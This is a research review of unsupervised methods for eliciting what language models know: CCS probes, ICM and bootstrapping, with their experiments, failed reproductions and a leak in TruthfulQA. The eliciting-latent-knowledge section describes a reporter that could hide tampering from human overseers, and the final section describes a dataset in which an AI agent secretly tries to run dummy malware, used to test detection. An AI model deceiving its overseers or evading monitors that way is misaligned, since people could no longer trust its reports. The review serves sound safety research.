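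Even if a linear probe for some irrelevant feature exists, training may not find it. Which probe CCS finds depends on its inductive bias, which depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. The theorems show that when CCS does find truth, the losses cannot explain why. We need experiments to learn how often it finds something else.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested three language models, which were Chinchilla (a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters), T5 (which Burns and colleagues also used), and a version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions. For each setting, they ran CCS from 50 random starts. They also tried PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves into two clusters, and trained an ordinary probe with labels.

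Farquhar and colleagues first tested unsupervised methods on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair got the same word. The methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations without these words, but accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the words were added. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy.

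A probe can give opposite answers to two texts that end in the same word by using the product of two features. Let a be 1 if the text calls the review "positive" and −1 if it calls it "negative", and let w be 1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". Normalization removes a. A probe that used w alone would give both texts the same score and have a high consistency loss. But the product aw has opposite signs in the two texts, so a probe that uses it is perfectly consistent, even though its answer about each review depends only on the added word.

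No weighted sum of a and w equals a·w, so a linear probe can find this feature only if the model's activations already encode the product. The results suggest that Chinchilla's activations do. Truth is also a product of this kind, since the text is true when a·s = 1, where s is 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one. A normalization that removed every such product would remove truth too.

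The unsupervised methods did not always pick up the added words instead of the topic. With Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still identified a text's topic well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected by the added words. With the original T5, every unsupervised method was close to chance on the topic task even without the added words, although the probe trained on labels solved it.

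### Alice's opinions

Real datasets rarely have random words at the end of each question, but they may well include somebody's opinion. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review and stated, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. It ended by asking "What do you think?" and answering "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several.

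This doesn't show that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes, because the feature may only register whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, as Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote. Both explanations predict the same output for every text in the experiment, so the results cannot distinguish between them. The result is also partly due to the prompt. A speaker who copies Alice would think what she thinks, so "I think it is positive" could be an accurate statement about the speaker even when the review is negative.

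The third experiment removed the matching words. The task was to choose the correct topic for a short text from two options, and half the texts were about companies. In the ordinary prompt, Alice answered three examples correctly. In the modified prompt, she gave wrong answers for companies because she opposed capitalism and wanted to avoid the word. The prompt then presented a new text without her view of it, and ended with a statement that Alice had picked one of the two options.

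With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. CCS did well on the other topics, so this was not a general failure. Farquhar and colleagues used only those other topics to choose each probe's sign, because choosing it on companies could have hidden the effect.

Again, "opinion" may not be the right word for what the probes found. Alice avoids saying "company", but nothing suggests that she mistakes companies for animals. The prompt ends with a report of what she says, so when the text is about a company, the wrong topic makes that report accurate. A probe that tracked whether the report was accurate, or just likely, would also give the wrong topic for companies. Still, the experiment shows that CCS can find either of two features on the same data, and that the one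 it finds may be useless for the intended task.

The effect was also less general than in the earlier experiments. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, as did CCS with the instruction-trained T5. With the original T5, CCS probes mostly separated companies from everything else, whether or not the text included Alice's politics. Burns and colleagues would have kept only the run with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50. Keeping one run would have hidden the disagreement among the runs, and the theorems give no reason to expect the lowest-loss run to be correct.

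### Changing only the instructions

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and compared three natural ways of writing the prompt, with no distracting feature added. The plain version gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second added instructions at the start to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The third attributed the same instructions to a "Professor Smith".

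On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did better with either set of instructions than with the plain prompt. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and the original T5 mostly performed at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if these methods detect knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong. CCS requires a model to judge whether a text is true while processing it, and instructions to avoid myths may make the model more likely to do so. The activations would then contain more information about truth, so a method that finds truth should work better. The result does show a practical problem, though, because Farquhar and colleagues needed the correct answers to tell which prompt worked best, and someone without those answers would have to guess.

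### Detecting the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simpler texts. Each contrast pair was a plain statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used Meta's LLaMA 30b and two sets of statements, one about science and one about companies. The probes had very low losses, but their accuracy was only between 50 and 57 percent, and the evaluation method guaranteed at least 50 percent. The table shows results for probes on three of the model's 60 layers.

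| Layer | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the plain statements and about half of the negations were true, so a good truth probe would average about 0.5 on both. The first two probes rated almost every plain statement as true and almost every negation as false. They had learned to detect negation, the feature that normalization is supposed to remove. The third was consistent in some other way and was no more accurate.

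The reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, and this nonlinearity may explain why normalization failed. Subtracting each half's average ensures that any linear probe gives both halves the same average score before the sigmoid. A nonlinear probe can use other differences between the halves, such as how two activations vary together. However, Levinstein and Herrmann say the other methods they tried gave similar results. They agree that a better normalization might remove the problem.

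LLaMA 30b may also have lacked a truth feature that CCS could find. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes only on labeled plain statements. These probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts from outside their training data, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated versions. When the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. If no easily readable feature tracked truth in both kinds of sentence, changing the loss could not have made CCS work.

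Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection doesn't depend on how well these probes performed. For any statement x and any property P that it might have, the laws of probability require that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

Scandium's atomic number is 21, but few people have any opinion on whether it is. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could rate that statement 0 and its negation 1, which would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

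But this probe has to treat a statement and its negation differently. If it applied the test "true and commonly believed" to both, it would rate both statements about scandium as false and have a high consistency loss. A linear probe applies the same weights to both, so it could find the lopsided feature only if the activations happened to encode it. Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, "most people believe it", needs only one rule, because on any question where most people share an opinion, they believe either the statement or its negation. What people believe is therefore a more plausible alternative to truth than an arbitrary combination of properties.

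### Someone who has been fooled

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described this danger. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. A second network, the reporter, uses the first network's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If a thief plans to tamper with the camera, the first network must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly. The aim is to get the reporter to reveal the tampering.

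People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. The reporter may learn to translate what the first network has computed into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. Or it may learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video, making it a human simulator. In the training cases, the person watching is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool the person. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

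CCS doesn't train on human labels, so it doesn't directly reward copying human mistakes, but its losses don't penalize a human simulator either. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and placed a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. A guard watching the video believes that the diamond is in the room, that nobody has stolen it, and that the camera is working. These beliefs are false but consistent with each other, so they pass the same logical tests as Aristotle's opinions.

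A purely logical test can expose the guard only if some of the guard's beliefs conflict. Real people have conflicting beliefs, so a demanding set of tests might distinguish a typical person's opinions from the contents of a more coherent model. Those tests would not expose a careful person who had received false information, and a capable language model can presumably represent such a person too.

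Christiano and colleagues also consider checks that compare different situations. Suppose two cases are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious on video in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, people have reason to suspect that it is a human simulator. But training against such checks could produce a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent to the people applying them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people seem to need other principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between coherent stories.

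They describe this argument as far from conclusive. Maintaining a consistent false story across many situations might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case a penalty on computation could favor the honest reporter. They also want a method that works in the worst case, so they count any conceivable failure against a proposal, however unlikely. Their argument shows that a consistent reporter might be a human simulator, but not that training would usually produce one.

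### Would more logic help?

One reply to the theorems is that negation is the weakest of the available constraints. A method could also check conjunctions. Once A and B have labels, only one label for "A and B" is correct, so a feature that varies at random has a 50 percent chance of fitting one conjunction and about a one in a million chance of fitting 20 separate ones. "Banana" and "Shed" would almost certainly fail this test.

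Farquhar and colleagues agree that richer constraints could eliminate the most trivial distractors, but a coherent character's beliefs would still pass. The experiments with Alice don't show whether a linear probe would find such beliefs, since matching words or accurate reports could explain the results. The researchers also looked for probes that tracked the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the probes they found were mostly inconsistent and had low accuracy. They still expected the effect to exist, and thought Chinchilla might have been too weak or their code faulty.

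### How many features resemble truth?

A model may represent several features that behave like truth, but Burns expects it to represent only a few of them consistently. When the model processes an ordinary question, it may be useful to encode whether a statement is true and whether a person would accept it, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would accept it, unless the prompt mentions him. Burns therefore suggests that researchers could run a method like CCS repeatedly to list the candidates, requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

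They would then have to choose from the list, which Burns usually imagines would take one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Ten bits would be enough for 1,024. He suggests separating what a model knows from what people believe by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these, a feature for human belief should be close to 50 percent, while one for the model's knowledge should be confidently "true" or "false".

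Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Language models can represent many features, and much of their training text comes from people who disagree. A model can better predict what someone will write next if it represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. A list that left out the model's own knowledge would be useless, however carefully researchers chose from it.

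Farquhar and colleagues' experiments give Burns's proposal some support. When Alice's opinion dominated Chinchilla's activations, the texts still formed smaller groups according to whether the review was positive, and a probe trained with labels worked well in all of the experiments. A search that continued past the first feature might therefore have found the right one too. But this was an artificial case with one planted distractor, and neither Burns nor Farquhar and colleagues measured how many truth-like features a model represents in ordinary use.

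Choosing from the list could also be difficult, even if it takes few bits. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 candidates only if each answer eliminates half of those that remain, so researchers need reliable answers to questions on which the candidates disagree. If the last two candidates are the model's knowledge and the beliefs of well-informed people, the questions that separate them are the ones people are most likely to get wrong.

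Burns's test avoids this by relying on confidence instead of correct answers, but a CCS probe is poorly suited to measuring confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the losses push its outputs toward 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. A probe for human belief might therefore give confident answers even where people don't know the answer. The test would also have to change if the rival were another superhuman system simulated by the model, since that system could be as confident as the model.

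Farquhar and colleagues suggest looking beyond consistency for differences in how a model represents truth and other features. If a model stored its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it attributes to others, that difference could identify the right candidate even when every candidate was perfectly coherent.

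## Can a model label data by making its labels predict one another?

The CCS losses score each contrast pair separately, so reversing the answers to any subset of questions doesn't change the total loss. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) links the questions by requiring that a language model can predict each label from all the others. Labels can meet this requirement if they follow one standard throughout, but usually not if some are reversed at random. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced ICM in June 2025 and was revised in January 2026, presents this as an answer to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS.

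### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into a list of claims to label. A prompt might give a math problem and a proposed solution, then end with "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". The model is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training on human answers or ratings.

The first part of the score is mutual predictability. ICM puts all the other labeled claims into the prompt as examples and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. It does this for each label in turn. If D is the set of claims xᵢ with their labels yᵢ, the score is

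P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims).

The score is close to zero when the model can predict every label with near certainty, and becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this score with the joint probability of the labels, for which the model predicts each label only from the ones before it.

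Mutual predictability alone rewards giving every claim the same label. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 when the prompt contains the other 99 claims with their correct labels. The labeling's score, the sum of the log probabilities, is then 100 × log 0.9, or about −10.5. If the prompt instead labels the other 99 claims "True", the model may give the next "True" a probability of 0.99 by continuing the pattern. Labeling every claim "True" would then score higher, at about −1.0, even though half of the labels are wrong.

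ICM therefore also counts contradictions. In the math task, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct. In a comparison task, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. If I(D) is the number of violations, the full objective is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α is usually 50. With so large an α, the penalty is weak. If the 100 claims form 50 opposite pairs, labeling them all "True" breaks every pair. The published formula counts each broken pair twice, so the penalty is 100 and U is about −150, while the correct labels score about −527. The paper reports that maximizing U still leaves many contradictions, which is why the search also removes them directly.

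Four claims from the paper show how the two parts work together. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. As with the parcel, there are 16 possible labelings, and the consistency rule leaves four. Two of these label dishonest behavior as more harmless in one pair and less harmless in the other, so the labels of one pair poorly predict those of the other. Of the remaining two, one labels honest behavior as more harmless in both pairs, and the other labels dishonest behavior as more harmless in both.

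The mirror images satisfy the consistency rule equally well, but the model can distinguish them because the prompt uses the word "harmless" and the model learned in training how people use that word. ICM can therefore determine the sign, which CCS does not.

### The search

The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions among them. It then repeats four steps:

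1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. The search favors unlabeled claims that share a consistency rule with labeled ones.
2. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the other labels.
3. Repair any contradictions by trying every consistent combination of labels for the two claims involved and choosing the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

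The temperature T starts at 10 and is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a minimum of 0.01. The search accepts some setbacks early on, which helps it escape from poor labelings, and becomes stricter as T falls. Because the repair comes before the comparison, a correct new label can overturn an older wrong one. On one dataset, starting with every label deliberately wrong lowered accuracy only moderately.

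Adding a label usually lowers U, because it adds a negative term to P(D). Under the published formula, a label with probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3 if the other labels stay as predictable as before. ICM would accept that label 59 percent of the time at the first step, but only 5 percent at the hundredth. For a label with probability 0.99, the acceptance rates are 95 and 76 percent. The search therefore tends to label the easy claims first, and it can return to the harder ones when it has more examples for the prompt.

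### Results on four tasks

The researchers used ICM to label about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of three tasks, then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on those labels. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct; in TruthfulQA, whether an answer is true; and in Alpaca, which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

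The table gives accuracy in percent. The third column shows models that learned from the benchmark's correct labels, except on Alpaca, where the labels came from crowd workers.

| Task | No examples or training | Correct or crowd labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 48 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 (crowd) | 68.0 | 53.0 |
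| Author gender | about 65 | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about one point of training on correct labels. On Alpaca, it did better than training on crowd labels, but the test labels were also human opinions. Each test label was the majority view of four people, while each training label was one person's noisier judgment.

The gender task was meant to represent tasks that models do better than people. Five annotators labeled 60 percent of 100 test examples correctly, compared with about 80 percent for ICM.

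The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments with a copy of the data without labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training an assistant

The search described above needs all the labeled examples to fit into one prompt, which is impractical for long conversations. To train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model first labels all the data without examples. They then divide the data into parts, train the model on all parts but one, and have it relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, they keep the label the model is most confident about and change the others to agree with it. This version does not use an acceptance rule or compute U.

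The researchers used this method to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on math and coding.

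The first version of the work made a stronger claim, but about weaker models. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku both beat their human-supervised counterparts. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 percent, so it apparently learned something from them that it could not learn from its own labels.

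### Poems about the sun

The researchers also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the "correct" answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance.

Even a better search would have failed, because ICM's inputs don't show whether the person likes or dislikes poems about the sun. Someone with the opposite taste could have supplied the same poems and the same question. The sun labels are perfectly coherent, since one simple rule generates them all, but so are labels based on rhyme or length. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts already salient to the model. For a private preference, someone has to supply labels or describe the preference in the prompt.

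### How much do simpler methods achieve?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM its success depends on. It used the same datasets and compared simpler methods by how much each one closed the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. If those accuracies are 50 and 70 percent, a method that reaches 60 percent closes half of the gap.

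Their simplest method, which put two examples with random labels into the prompt, recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples must help in some other way, probably by clarifying the task and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correctly labeled examples. Results on Alpaca are therefore weak evidence about the quality of a method's labels, at least when the model uses them as examples in a prompt.

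Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K. With random labels, accuracy never rose above about 61 percent, while 16 correctly labeled examples brought it to about 68 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by bootstrapping, or using the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. The model first answers without examples. Eight of its answers then become examples for a second round, and 128 answers from that round become examples for the test questions. In each round, half of the examples are labeled "True" and half "False" so that a single label doesn't fill the prompt.

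They combined this with a consistency step that, when answers conflict, labels the one the model is most confident about "True" and the others "False". With prompting, bootstrapping with this step recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap. When they trained the model instead, random labels recovered 62 to 96 percent of the gap and the combined method recovered 91 to 99 percent.

These experiments show that ICM's explicit score and search are mostly unnecessary on these datasets. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping also uses earlier labels to choose each new one. Shrivastava and colleagues note that this often makes the labels more predictable from one another, even though bootstrapping never measures that predictability.

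They also found that the original prompts mistakenly ended with a space. Llama models normally treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so after an extra space they tend to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is" and an extra space, the model continued with a distance in kilometers instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labeled examples. The extra space may also have lowered ICM's published scores, so comparing them directly with those of the simpler methods is somewhat unfair to ICM.

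### More training data

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled examples as the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, models trained on correct labels improved by around ten percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but the extra data still gave little or no benefit.

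A likely reason is that a small training set mainly gets a model to use what it has already learned, while a large one also teaches it new things, and a model's own labels are a poor source of new knowledge. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Its labels might still work as well as correct ones, but the results for the simpler methods and the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model make that doubtful.

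Testing it would also take a lot of computation. Each time ICM evaluates a label, it recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

### Failed reproductions

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca or author gender with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On author gender, it rose to about 65 percent, then fell to about 60 percent. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble.

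Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have given useful labels, but finding the peak requires correct answers. Knowing how U changed during the decline would show whether the objective or the search caused it. Qiu and colleagues saw occasional collapses with a related method and made them less common by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original predictions.

### The leak in TruthfulQA

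For TruthfulQA, the paper describes the consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule in use was much more informative, because its consistency groups came from the answer key. It required answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they differed.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same correct label. The rule therefore revealed to the algorithm that they were either all true or all false. Since the answers contradict one another, they must all be false, and the model can work that out without knowing anything about cities.

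Five answers to a question can be labeled true or false in 32 ways, or in six if at most one answer can be true. The leaked groups leave only two ways, each with every label reversed from the other, so recognizing one obvious falsehood is enough to label all five correctly. The ICM researchers deleted the labels from the data file in their check, but this would not fix the problem if the file still recorded the groups.

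The leak probably does not explain most of the result. In the ICM paper's test, removing the consistency rule lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. Bootstrapping without the rule also came closer with each round to the accuracy reached with correct labels. But the published 90.9 percent is not a clean measure of what the model can do without labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their results comparable, so their consistency results on TruthfulQA have the same problem.

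### Which claims hold up?

The finding that a base model can nearly match the accuracy of correct labels on small training sets looks sound, since several simple methods achieve it too. The gender result also holds, but it shows less about ICM than it first seemed to. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent accuracy without any examples, ten points higher than the original figure, possibly because the prompts differed. The model was therefore already well ahead of the human annotators before any elicitation, and ICM could add at most a few points.

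The importance of mutual predictability is still in dispute. The revised ICM paper calls it the most important part of the method. It reports that without the consistency rule, ICM's best results were often just as good, but it was more likely to give every example the same label, which happened almost every time on Alpaca. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up work wrote that it had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another person replicating the method found consistency to be a much larger factor. The two sides overlap, since Fabien Roger is an author of both the revised paper and the study by Shrivastava and colleagues.

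Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a version of mutual predictability for probes, which looks for labels that a probe can predict from a model's activations. It did about as well as CCS. They suggest that both methods work by finding features that separate the examples by a wide margin, which CCS's confidence loss encourages.

The best evidence that coherence matters comes from an experiment that compared ICM's labels with equally accurate ones, made by adding random errors to correct labels. Models did substantially worse with the randomly corrupted labels. A plausible reason is that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that fits the model's own understanding of the task, while random mistakes contradict the examples around them.

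*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports the same result in a different setting. Feng is also an author of the ICM paper. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to label claims about how the majority of a group would answer opinion survey questions, then gave a chat model those labels as examples for new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B and surveys from 13 countries, accuracy was 71.7 percent with ICM's labels and about 71 percent with the real survey answers. Labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent gave 67.0 percent. Across six models and four datasets, the less coherent labels did worse in 23 of 24 comparisons.

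Random labels gave 61.4 percent, less than the 63.9 percent that the chat model reached without examples, so clarifying the format was not enough on this task. The method also needs a capable model, since ICM's examples made the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, worse on three of the four datasets.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, an independent study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to moral judgments with four base models. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81 percent of the time, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. Results varied by subject. With one model, Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on judging which of two situations was more pleasant. Neither this study nor that of Mahbub and colleagues compared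 ICM with bootstrapping, so they are stronger evidence for the quality of the labels than for the value of the search that produced them.

### Coherent according to whom?

Mahbub and colleagues also show how much ICM's labels depend on the prompt. On a survey of Americans, the labels were 89 percent accurate for Democrats and 90 percent accurate for Republicans. The claims named the group, so the two sets of labels answered different questions. But the model evidently contains at least two conflicting sets of opinions that are coherent enough for ICM to recover, and the prompt determined which one it found.

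A prompt that asks whether a claim is true offers less protection if people hold a consistent but mistaken view on the subject, because the model may predict the labels from that view as easily as from the facts. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of a powerful model. Canavan and colleagues later tested cases in which something other than truth is more salient, using bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute.

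In a small example from the surveys, less accurate labels were more coherent. ICM did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, so Mahbub and colleagues gave it one real survey answer in each of four runs, always for the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others. For Nigeria, accuracy on new questions rose by 33 points to 70 percent, while answers to randomly chosen questions raised it only to 42 percent. ICM's coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so searching longer for coherent labels would not have corrected the original ones.

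## What happens when another feature is more salient than truth?

Researchers have mostly tested CCS, ICM and bootstrapping on standard benchmarks, which share three properties that help these methods. Truth is usually the most salient difference between the possible answers, about half of the claims are true, and every question has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues point out that real data often lack these properties. For example, someone searching for malicious code will have mostly harmless samples. To measure the effect, they built datasets that each remove one of these properties.

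The datasets stand in for tasks that are too hard for people to label. Each method can use unlabeled examples of the hard task, labeled examples of a much easier task, or both. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on the easy labels in the hope that the result carries over to the hard task.

Every method gives each claim a truth score. The prompting methods compare the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". Their prompts include no examples, randomly labeled examples, or examples the model labeled itself (bootstrapping). The probing methods are CCS, PCA, untrained random probes, and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels and prompted the model with correctly labeled examples. These ceilings help show whether a method failed because the model lacked the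 information or because the method didn't find it.

The models were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. They judged each claim without first reasoning step by step. Both are much weaker than today's best models, which may represent truth more strongly.

### A professor's answer

The first test used GSM8K, the grade-school math problems from the ICM experiments. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, along with a claim that the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. In one version, they added a statement that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, they added exclamation points, question marks and periods to the solution, and in a third they put it in the past or future tense.

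The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the added punctuation, and within 2 with the change of tense.

A 10-point drop in accuracy can hide a large effect, because the professor is right half the time. Suppose a method that is normally 80 percent accurate instead repeats the professor's choice on a third of the questions. It will be 50 percent accurate on those questions and 80 percent accurate on the rest, which averages to 70 percent.

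### Asking for one feature and getting another

The professor's answer was added artificially, but the next two datasets already contain competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues ran every method twice, once with a prompt about whether the statement was left-wing and once with a prompt about whether it was factually correct.

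Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA components, which combine many directions into one score, gave labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When the prompt was about politics, the ensembles did too. The 8-billion-parameter model may not contain the information needed to tell whether many of these statements are true, but that alone would produce labels that match neither feature, and these matched political leaning.

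The second dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites. When prompts asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception, although it had failed on LIAR, and the PCA ensembles that had worked on LIAR failed here. Someone without labels could not have known which of the two methods to trust on each dataset.

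Canavan and colleagues conclude, as Farquhar and colleagues did, that the methods mostly find the most salient feature. But they infer which features are salient from the same results that salience is supposed to explain, so the explanation is partly circular. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Researchers could measure this variation separately, at least for the features they think to look for.

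### Training data that are nearly all alike

The second test varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0 to 100 percent. CCS and PCA should do badly at both extremes, because the usual normalization removes the truth feature when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA got much worse. But when all were incorrect, both did about as well as they had on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

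This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Suppose the activations represent correctness as a number, and three wrong solutions have values of −0.2, −1 and −1.8. Subtracting their average leaves 0.8, 0 and −0.8, so the solutions still vary widely along the correctness direction. If correct solutions are more alike, with values such as 0.9, 1 and 1.1, subtraction leaves only −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

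The results were worse on the Ctrl-Z dataset, where each example is a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing an assigned task or secretly trying to download and run a dummy malware file. Each method's score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. That probe doesn't use these training data, so their balance can't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

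Scores on Ctrl-Z were low even with balanced training data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length. The safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall, so picking up on length instead of safety would not help a method tell them apart.

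The dataset also contains a shortcut that could make a method look better than it is. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would rank those 58 percent correctly and the rest at chance, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. That is higher than almost every score on the unbalanced data.

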